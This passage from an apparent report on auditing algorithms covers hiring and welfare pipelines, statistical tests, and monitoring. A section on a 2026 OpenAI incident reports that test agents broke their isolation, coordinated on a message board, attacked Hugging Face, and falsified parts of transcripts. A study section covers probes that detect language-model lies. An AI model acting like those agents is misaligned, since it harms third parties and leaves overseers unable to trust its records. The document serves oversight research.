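Auditors can also ask people to donate their own records. Donors may not be typical of everyone the system assesses, and their records do not give auditors access to the model. Auditors who know how an organisation built its model can try to train a replica. In 2023, the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net did this for the family allowance fund's fraud-detection model. The group knew what the model optimised but had no real case records and could not query the model, so it tested its replica on invented profiles of typical claimants. Findings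 from a replica apply to the original only if the two are similar enough.

Outside investigations are also easy to stop or hinder. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, ended an investigation of Instagram's algorithms under corporate pressure, and a vendor's secrecy hindered the audit of Barcelona's public job service.

### What published code reveals

X published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. The feed is a pipeline that gathers about 1,700 posts, scores them, filters them and mixes the survivors with advertisements. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and followed each decision backwards through some 615,000 lines of code, until they found its source or the trail left the published files. They sorted the components into four classes:

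| Class | What an auditor can read | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | The feed drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75, unless X has changed this default |
| Interface only | The request and the kind of answer | Grok, X's language model, labels posts as spam or low quality |
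| Opaque | Only a name | A table lists "evergreen" posts that qualify for extra distribution |

The components that rank and filter posts depend largely on the last two classes. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 "dead ends", where running code relies on something X did not publish. For example, 30 weights determine how much each predicted reaction, such as a like or a reply, adds to a post's score. All 30 are zero in the published code, and X sets the real values elsewhere, so readers can see which reactions X predicts but not how much each one affects the score.

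Published code can also mislead auditors. The 2025 files still contain parts of the 2023 system that the current feed no longer uses, including filters against "competitor" accounts. These leftovers refer to 36 settings that no longer exist. An auditor who doesn't check which code still runs could accuse X of a practice it has dropped. The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of paying "verified" authors by four for their followers and by two for other viewers, but those multipliers no longer run. Verification is still an input to the ranking model, but auditors cannot tell from the published files how much it matters.

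Outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a company runs. X also released a rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. Their audit is most useful as a guide to what auditors could request next. For example, an auditor could ask X to score matched posts with the verification input on and off, to test whether paying for verification raises a post's score.

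### The data a statistical audit needs

Zaccour and colleagues tested how incomplete or altered data affects one of the simplest audit tasks, measuring a gap between two groups. They used records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income residents of New York State. For each dataset, they trained a model on 70% of the records and audited it with the rest. They then degraded the audit data and counted how many of the resulting estimates stayed within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the complete data.

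| Change to the audit data | Estimates within the original interval |
|---|---|
| 70% fewer records | 68% |
| 1% of the disadvantaged group's values missing from the five most important features | 72% |
| The same missing values, with the auditor using a replica of the model | 25% |
| Artificial records in place of real ones (three of the four generators tested) | At most 8% |

An estimate outside the interval can still lead to the right conclusion, but small samples sometimes reversed the result. When the parole model disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points, it appeared to disadvantage white people in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500. Late stages of a pipeline often have samples this small. In the hiring example, only 439 people reach an interview.

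An auditor who lacks the full list of a model's inputs may not realise that some are missing from the records used to test it. If auditors query a model with incomplete records, its answers change, and large disparities tend to look smaller. The New York results became unreliable after Zaccour and colleagues removed only two or three of the least important features.

Some organisations offer synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones without describing real people. Four generators of such data all hid or understated disparities. Data from one of them, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal however large the real gap was.

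Tables of totals protected privacy with much less distortion. Zaccour and colleagues used differential privacy to add random noise to each group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions. A smaller "privacy budget" means more noise. Estimates were reliable with a budget of about 0.5 for 1,000 people and 0.05 for more than 5,000, so an organisation could publish such tables routinely. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables, without added noise, to compare how the tax authority's childcare allowance algorithm treated men and women. Its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But tables cannot show what causes a gap between groups, and they cover only the groups that somebody chose to count.

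These simulations may overstate how well real audits work. They introduced one defect at a time and assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race and true outcome, but real auditors often lack this information.

### Trading access for data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether more queries or more computing power could make up for limited access to a model. In place of a human auditor, they used a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how many of the target model's internal layers the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how many parameters (adjustable values) it had, which was their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

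| Task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B) | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

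The fairness gap was the difference between two groups' average predictions, which is close to a difference in selection rates. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to measure it.

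In the second task, a dishonest developer replied to some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, access to the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the area to roughly 0.7, so many manipulated answers remained hard to detect even with full access. More queries improved detection up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

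The third task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. Access to one internal layer raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data could not fully replace that first layer. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score.

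The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie. High scores on the kinds of lies used in training are therefore weak evidence that an auditor could detect new kinds.

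The first two tasks used small synthetic classifiers with five inputs each, so their exact figures do not carry over to commercial hiring or welfare models. For those tasks, Goyal and colleagues trained each probe on more than 1,000 models whose true gaps or manipulated answers they already knew, a collection that a real auditor does not have. Better audit methods might achieve more with the same resources. None of the experiments covered a multi-stage pipeline, in which an auditor may need records of what passes between stages more than access to the inside of any model.

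The study supports matching auditors' access to the question they are investigating. An auditor measuring a gap in a model's outputs may be able to use more queries instead of internal access, but outputs alone may be useless for checking whether the answers are genuine.

### Evidence that misleads

Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor queries the system that people actually use. An organisation could connect the auditor to a different version, or alter some answers, as in Goyal and colleagues' second task. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the test cases can also adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

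An organisation can mislead auditors without giving them false evidence, by choosing a favourable period or sample or by supplying data of such poor quality that it hides disparities. This may be unintentional, since the people who prepare the data may not know which missing features matter.

Auditors can reduce these risks by choosing their own test inputs, keeping them secret until the test, and comparing the answers with logged decisions about real people. They can also ask how large the sample is, how the organisation selected it and what was removed from it.

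In a pipeline, auditors can also check whether the number of people leaving one stage matches the number entering the next. In the hiring example, 420 women pass the cut-off. If the recruiter's files contain only 380 women, the auditor should find out whether the other 40 withdrew, took another route or went missing from the records. This check is strongest when the vendor and the employer keep separate records, because if one organisation controls every source, the figures could match and still be incomplete.

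### The case for restriction

Companies restrict access mainly to protect trade secrets, privacy and security. Cen and Alur write that the training procedure is arguably a commercial model's most valuable intellectual property. Training data and case files contain personal information. Publishing exact moderation rules would help people evade them, as Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge. Even black-box access carries some risk, because researchers have used ordinary queries to infer a model's characteristics and extract its training data.

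Casper and colleagues reply that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit these risks. An auditor can analyse a model through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room. Contracts can impose confidentiality, as they do in other industries with audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that stronger assurance may require meeting notes, decision logs, and access to a model's weights or permission to modify it, and that deeper access needs more protection. But in January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to closed models.

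Companies can also give auditors access similar to an employee's. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) favour such "embedded" assessments, usually in the company's offices, where the company can supervise the auditors and control what they take away. Regulators already work on site in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of the systems the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessments.

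Security measures do not remove every reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may fear auditors will discover improprieties that could damage their reputation or expose them to legal action. They propose that companies have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information, that auditors keep editorial control, and that reports state whether any removal affects the conclusions. Embedded auditors may also be less independent than outsiders, and only a few organisations are likely to get such access.

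### The investigation of OpenAI's security incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and worked with METR and Redwood Research on a third-party assessment of the agents' behaviour.

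METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The parties had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

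The investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned remedies. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did but not assess the stages that should have stopped them.

The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data in OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request what they needed. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

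To check their dataset for gaps, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also found that the agents under audit had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts to make it appear that they had run a different command.

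The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. Other copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attacking agents. METR acknowledges that the model made errors and that the investigators could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately deceptive.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also discloses that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. The terms that Charnock and colleagues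 propose would have given OpenAI a much narrower right to remove information.

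## Testing each stage statistically

Even when the records are complete and accurate, a difference in pass rates can arise by chance. If men pass an interview at a higher rate than women, the interviewers may favour men, or the men in that recruitment round may happen to have been stronger. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the records. An auditor can run such a test at every stage, but the later stages often have too few people to give a conclusive result.

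### Choosing the denominator

The denominator of a rate is the number of people who could have counted towards it. A stage's selection rate covers everyone who entered it, but a false negative rate covers only the capable people among them, who may be few. An audit of 10,000 decisions can therefore contain an error rate that is calculated from a few dozen people.

Counting records instead of people makes a sample look larger than it is, because records from the same person are not independent evidence. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which examines whether fairness audits give the same result when repeated, includes a hospital dataset in which one comparison between racial groups covers 43 readmissions in one group and 31 in the other. Those readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients.

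### Size and significance

To find adverse impact, Bommasani and colleagues require a statistically significant difference as well as a breach of the four-fifths rule. They check significance with a z-test. If the groups have selection rates *a* and *b* and contain *m* and *n* people, and *p* is the selection rate of both groups together, then:

*z = (a − b) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n)]*

A z of 1.96 or more corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if both groups had the same chance of passing.

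A confidence interval shows which impact ratios are compatible with the data. If *x* and *y* people passed from the two groups, a common approximation is:

*s = √(1/x − 1/m + 1/y − 1/n)*

*95% interval: from ratio ÷ e^(1.96s) to ratio × e^(1.96s)*

Two invented cases show why the ratio alone can mislead:

| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
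| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 0.57 to 1.07 | 1.57 | 0.12 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,750 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 3.54 | 0.0004 |

Neither employer meets both conditions for adverse impact. The small employer breaks the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. If one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.80, which meets the rule. The large employer meets the rule easily, but its disparity is almost certainly real. Statistical tests can't determine whether a real disparity of 5% matters.

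A verdict is unsettled when its interval contains the threshold. *Same Model, Different People* estimates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the audit's records and recalculating the result each time. It also compares verdicts on the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. In one set of comparisons, 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts with the threshold inside the interval changed with the settings, while none of the 43 with the threshold outside it changed.

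*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, found an impact ratio below 0.80 in one of 34 comparisons. The ratio was 0.774, based on selection rates of 50.0% for names suggesting white men and 64.6% for names suggesting Black women. The comparison used only 24 invented profiles, and the paper calls the result a screening statistic because the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error and is easily violated in samples this small.

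### Why evidence thins out down the pipeline

Applying the same formulas to the hiring pipeline gives these results:

| Stage | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 500 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.92 | 0.0003 |
| Recruiter's review | 250 of 500 | 189 of 420 | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Interview | 50 of 250 | 34 of 189 | 0.90 | 0.61 to 1.33 | 0.60 |
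| Whole pipeline | 50 of 1,000 | 34 of 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.04 | 0.07 |

The review and the interview have the same ratio, but the interval for the interview is almost three times as wide. The whole pipeline has the worst ratio, but its disparity is not statistically significant. The pipeline's ratio is the product of the stage ratios, so the values of *s*² for the three stages add up to the value for the whole. The interview has the fewest people and contributes 85% of that total, so most of the uncertainty about the pipeline comes from this stage. An auditor who tested only the job offers would report no significant disparity, although there is strong evidence of one at the cut-off.

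Low selection rates make disparities even harder to detect. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real disparity, and auditors usually aim for 80%. To detect an impact ratio of 0.80 with that power, an auditor needs about 390 people per group if the selection rates are 50% and 40%, but about 6,700 per group if they are 5% and 4%. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate these sample sizes before an audit, including for error rates and for groups of unequal size.

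Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects half of all people, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before their test finds a disadvantage. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all rejected. Their method uses a standard large-sample test when each group has at least 30 acceptances and 30 rejections. For smaller counts, it uses a Bayesian calculation that starts with all combinations of rates equally plausible, updates their probabilities with the observed counts and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting probability.

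### Many comparisons

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair system, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version is slightly less strict because it applies the full Bonferroni standard only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor flags, which suits a search through hundreds of jobs.

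Bommasani and colleagues analyzed data from the vendor pymetrics. Across all 1,746 positions combined, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by pymetrics had also pooled the data and found no cause for concern. But pooling can hide opposite disparities. If an algorithm recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates could still be equal. The researchers therefore separately tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

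| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian applicants | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic applicants | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |

The correction removes most of the apparent evidence of adverse impact on Hispanic applicants but leaves 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may still matter in law, because a regulator can investigate a single employer. That employer's position would then be the only one tested, although the regulator may have picked it because it looked bad.

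### A video moderation pipeline

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, tested three stages of MTikGuard, a classifier that other researchers had published for keeping harmful TikTok videos away from children. MTikGuard is a research system, separate from TikTok's own moderation. It takes frames from a video, transcribes the speech, reads any text on the screen and joins the speech and text into one string. It then cuts this string to at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). One encoder turns the remaining text into numbers, another does the same for the frames, and a final layer combines the two and decides whether to flag the video.

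The audit compared languages on 790 test clips. Only 200 of these were safe, and a false positive rate covers only safe clips:

| Language | Clips | Safe clips | Safe clips flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 482 | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6% to 16% |
| English | 234 | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3% to 20% |
| Not detected | 74 | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 5% to 45% |

The largest gap was 7.97 percentage points, with 2 of 12 clips flagged when no language was detected and 4 of 46 flagged when the language was English. Because the counts are so small, Subasi and Chudziak used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often the six flagged clips would split at least this unevenly if they fell at random among the 58. The p-value was 0.59. The test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, so the result is not evidence that the classifier treats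 languages equally. For an 80% chance, the classifier would have had to flag 45–50% of safe clips in the smallest group.

At the upstream stage, the researchers could use all 790 clips. The cap left a median of 57.4% of the text in Vietnamese clips and 76.2% in English ones. This difference had a p-value of 0.042 after Holm's correction for the four tests at this stage. It would not have been significant if they had treated these four tests and the six at the decision stage as one family.

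Subasi and Chudziak attribute the gap to the way the software splits words, since Vietnamese needs 6.9% more word pieces per character (corrected p = 0.001). That can explain only part of the gap, because keeping 57.4% of a text instead of 76.2% under the same cap implies a text about a third longer in word pieces. The rest is probably due to longer Vietnamese transcripts and captions. They treat the amount of text as equal because the difference was not significant (p = 0.18), but a non-significant result does not establish that the amounts are equal.

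At the middle stage, the auditors trained a simple model to guess a clip's language group from each encoder's output. The model did well above chance with the text encoder and no better than chance with the video encoder. The text result is weak evidence of unfairness, because any useful text encoder is likely to encode Vietnamese and English differently. The auditors also removed each input in turn. Without video, the gap in false positives disappeared, but only because the classifier flagged every clip.

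The audit covers a reimplementation of MTikGuard, because its developers never released their processed data. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt the data from the raw videos, retrained the classifier, and chose their own transcription and language-detection software. The cap of 64, however, comes from the original code. They did not retrain the classifier with a larger cap, so nobody knows whether the lost text changes any decision. Still, raising the cap is easy, and an audit of decisions alone would have given no reason to try it.

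### Outcomes that nobody observes

More data does not help if an earlier stage prevents the outcome from being known, as when an employer rejects an applicant or a bank refuses a loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An auditor who calculates error rates only from people who passed is using a sample that the audited system selected. If the standard is higher for one group, the members of that group who pass will be unusually strong.

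Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, address this problem in a hospital. Patients arrive at the emergency department, some go on to a ward, and some go to intensive care. The records show whether a patient died in hospital only for those whom doctors admitted. The model represents each decision in three steps:

1. It estimates a patient's average risk of death from recorded facts such as blood pressure and the main complaint.
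2. It draws the doctor's own estimate from a range around that average, because the doctor may notice something the record omits, such as slurred speech.
3. It sends the patient onward if the doctor's estimate exceeds a threshold, and to intensive care if it exceeds a higher one.

The researchers fit the risks and thresholds together to match both the admissions and the known deaths. Suppose men and women look equally ill in their records, but doctors send fewer women to intensive care and a larger share of those women die. A higher threshold for women would explain both facts. The fitted model can also estimate the risk of patients who went home.

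In 1,000 simulations with known answers, the model's average error in estimating how each recorded fact affects risk was 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the best of three ordinary regressions. When it predicted the outcomes of patients who had left after the first stage, its area under the curve was 0.786, compared with 0.743 for the best alternative. Sadhuka and colleagues generated the simulated patients from the model's assumptions, so the results show that the fitting works but don't test whether doctors behave as the model assumes.

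They then applied it to about 425,000 emergency visits at a Boston hospital, fitting it separately for women and men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk threshold for admission to hospital | 0.43% | 0.32% |
| Estimated risk threshold for intensive care | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Share of patients sent to intensive care | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Deaths among intensive care patients | 13.1% | 12.4% |

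Both differences in thresholds are statistically significant, but Sadhuka and colleagues describe them as small and do not conclude that doctors are biased. Women might, for instance, arrive more often when intensive care is nearly full, or have other illnesses that the model leaves out. The estimates for patients who went home are also unchecked, because the hospital's data do not include their outcomes. An employer could get more direct evidence by interviewing a random sample of the applicants below its cut-off, as well as reading their CVs.

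### Missing and inferred group data

Many audits also lack group labels. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact, because the analysis excluded positions with too few labelled applicants.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how missing demographic labels affect which method an audit recommends for making a model fairer. Using US census data, he compared audits with complete labels to audits with some or all labels hidden from the methods. The recommended method changed in 37.3% of cases, but it changed in 53.8% of cases when he reran the audit with complete labels and a new random seed. The comparison is not exact, because the rerun also drew somewhat different data. Tomar always used the true labels to measure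 the results, which an auditor with missing labels cannot do, so his findings do not show that missing labels are harmless to the measurement itself.

When labels are missing, auditors in US lending and insurance often infer race from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two facts: how common each race is among people with a given surname, and what share of each race lives in a given area. For each race:

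*probability of the race, given surname and area ∝ (share of people with the surname who are of that race) × (share of that race who live in the area)*

A newer version adds first names. Both versions assume that, among people of the same race, a person's name is unrelated to where they live, an assumption that fails when relatives live near each other.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked the newer version against 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. It labelled as white about a third of those who had. The researchers then compared average car insurance premiums for a standard driver in each voter's postcode, age group and sex:

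| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Stated race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.77 |

Wrong labels mix the groups together, which shrinks the measured differences between them. On its own, this would have reduced the figure for Black voters to $1.71. But the method's mistakes and the premiums both vary with the racial and economic make-up of a neighbourhood, and for Black voters this more than offset the shrinkage. The premiums in this dataset depend only on postcode, age and sex, so errors related to location probably matter more here than they would in a hiring audit. Even so, an auditor cannot assume that inferred labels always understate a disparity. Xin and colleagues cite work showing that an auditor generally cannot determine the true disparity from such labels, but can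 calculate the range of disparities compatible with the data.

### Overlapping groups

Parity between large groups can hide a disadvantage for a smaller one, such as Black women. Testing combinations of race, sex and age can reveal this, but each combination is smaller than the groups it comes from, and auditors must correct for many more tests. Ferrara and colleagues found that combining just two attributes in standard datasets could leave groups too small to support a finding of unfairness, even when a fixed threshold appeared to detect it.

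Tomar found that methods that narrowed a gap by race or by sex made matters worse for some combination of the two in 69.9% of cases. The figure was 55.0% when he compared two runs of the unmodified model that differed only in their random seed, so much of the apparent harm was ordinary variation among small groups. The worst-off group can also change when an audit is repeated, so an auditor should check that it stays the same before naming it.

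### Comparing people with the same qualifications

An employer may attribute a disparity to differences between applicants. Auditors can test this by comparing only people who match on accepted factors, such as experience, but the choice of factors affects the result, as it does in Colorado's insurance tests. Using voters' stated race, the extra premium for Black voters in Xin and colleagues' data falls from $2.66 to $2.55 after adjusting for age and sex, and to $1.74 after also adjusting for the area's income, poverty and unemployment.

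Adjusting for a qualification can also conceal a disparity if an earlier stage has biased that qualification. In the Boston data, Sadhuka and colleagues found that staff rated women as slightly less urgent than men with the same estimated risk of death. An auditor who compared men and women with the same urgency rating would therefore be comparing women with somewhat healthier men, and would find equal treatment if doctors admitted both at the same rate. The difference in ratings was only 0.03 points on a five-point scale, but a recruiter's rating of a CV could be much further off. Reporting the disparity with and without each adjustment shows readers how much the result depends on it.

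### Monitoring over time

An employer that monitors its pipeline between audits has to test the same ratio repeatedly. If it runs a separate test each month at the 5% level, a fair system has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Testing after every new case can also cause frequent false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied monitors that check whether an AI model used to grade other systems still agrees with human graders. A z-test rerun at every observation raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

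One remedy is to make each successive test stricter, for example by halving the permitted error rate every time. By the tenth test, a 5% level has shrunk to 0.005%, so real problems take a long time to detect. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that an auditor can check after every decision and stop at any time.

They imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the system is unfair. Suppose an auditor pairs each man with a woman as they reach the cut-off, and the sceptic stakes 20% of her money on the man doing better. If only the man passes, her wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. If only the woman passes, it shrinks by a factor of 0.8. If both pass or both fail, it stays the same. In general:

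*new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result)]*

A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the sceptic must fix her stake before she sees the results. If men and women have the same chance of passing, she cannot expect to gain, whatever she stakes. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of her wealth *ever* growing from $1 to $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however often anyone checks the results.

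With the pass rates in the hiring example, 50% and 42%, the sceptic wins 29% of the bets and loses 21%. Her wealth typically grows by about 0.6% per pair and reaches $20 after roughly 500 pairs. A real auditor does not know in advance which group is worse off, so Chugg and colleagues' method sets the size and direction of the stake from past results. Halving the disparity roughly quadruples the number of cases the test needs. Auditors who want to ignore trivial gaps can build a tolerance into the bet.

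On credit and census data, this test stayed within its permitted false alarm rate and was almost always faster than other tests with the same rate. Repeated tests without correction were sometimes faster, but had a very high false alarm rate. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to auditors who choose what to test next based on earlier results.

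The guarantee holds only if the data satisfy the test's assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports on related methods applied to real forecast streams. One family of detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends running a monitor on data known to be sound before trusting it, and deciding in advance how to respond to a possible false alarm.

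### Several streams at once

A pipeline produces many streams of results, one for each stage, job or group. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) ask how to raise one alarm if any stream shows a problem. They run a separate bet on each stream and compare four ways of combining the wealth from these bets. The standard Bonferroni method uses only the largest wealth and multiplies the threshold by the number of streams. The other three use the average wealth across streams, the product, or the midpoint of the two, which the researchers call the balanced test.

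Here are two invented cases with ten streams and a permitted false alarm rate of 1%:

| Method | Wealth needed | One stream at $2,000, nine at $0.50 | All ten streams at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (highest) | $1,000 | $2,000: alarm | $3: no alarm |
| Average | $100 | $200: alarm | $3: no alarm |
| Product | $100 | $3.91: no alarm | $59,049: alarm |
| Balanced | $100 | $102: alarm | $29,526: alarm |

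The product accumulates weak evidence from many streams, but losses in the good streams can outweigh the evidence from a single bad one. The balanced test works in both cases, and Bharti and colleagues prove that its expected delay is close to that of the better method in each.

Their simulations with 250 streams agree. When only a few streams had a fault, the product test had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was about as fast as Bonferroni and the average. When 75% of the streams had one, the product and balanced tests needed about 50 steps or fewer, and the other two took longer. The researchers also audited ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten types of scan. Its predictions were noticeably biased on eight of them, and the product and balanced tests detected this fastest. After they corrected the predictions for every type except colon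 endoscopy, Bonferroni and the average were fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

Multiplying wealth is safe only if the streams are independent. The results for "women" and "Black women" include some of the same people, so one run of bad luck would count twice, and both the product and the balanced test could exceed their permitted false alarm rate. Averaging avoids this problem, so it is safer for overlapping groups. An alarm from any of the combined tests means only that at least one stream has a problem. To find out which, the auditor has to apply the stricter threshold to each separate bet.

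## A seven-stage audit of Barcelona's public job service

Most of these tests need a count of the people who enter and leave each stage. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a free service that finds candidates for employers, but it kept such counts for only part of the process. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Gemma Galdón-Clavell audits the service in *Applied and Filtered*, from the arrival of a vacancy to the employer's choice. She had about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

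Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas, a company that sells algorithm audits. The audit was part of FINDHR, an EU-funded research project on discrimination in hiring. CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation* lists Eticas among the project's partners. The agency cooperated throughout, but neither it nor the auditors received TalentClue's matching rules or the results of any fairness tests by the vendor.

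### Who decides, and what they record

| Stage | Who decides | What the data contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy arrives | Employer | Sector, salary band, contract type | Any documented check for discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | Agency | Nothing usable | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Analyst picks keywords | Analyst | Nothing | The keywords |
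| 4. Search | Analyst sets filters, TalentClue matches and ranks | Nothing | Filters used, matching rules, weights |
| 5. Results | TalentClue | Candidates matched to the vacancy | Everyone the search left out |
| 6. Shortlist | Analyst | Whether the analyst shortlisted or discarded the candidate | Criteria and reasons |
| 7. Employer's choice | Employer | Some entries marked "hired" | Interviews, rejections and most outcomes |

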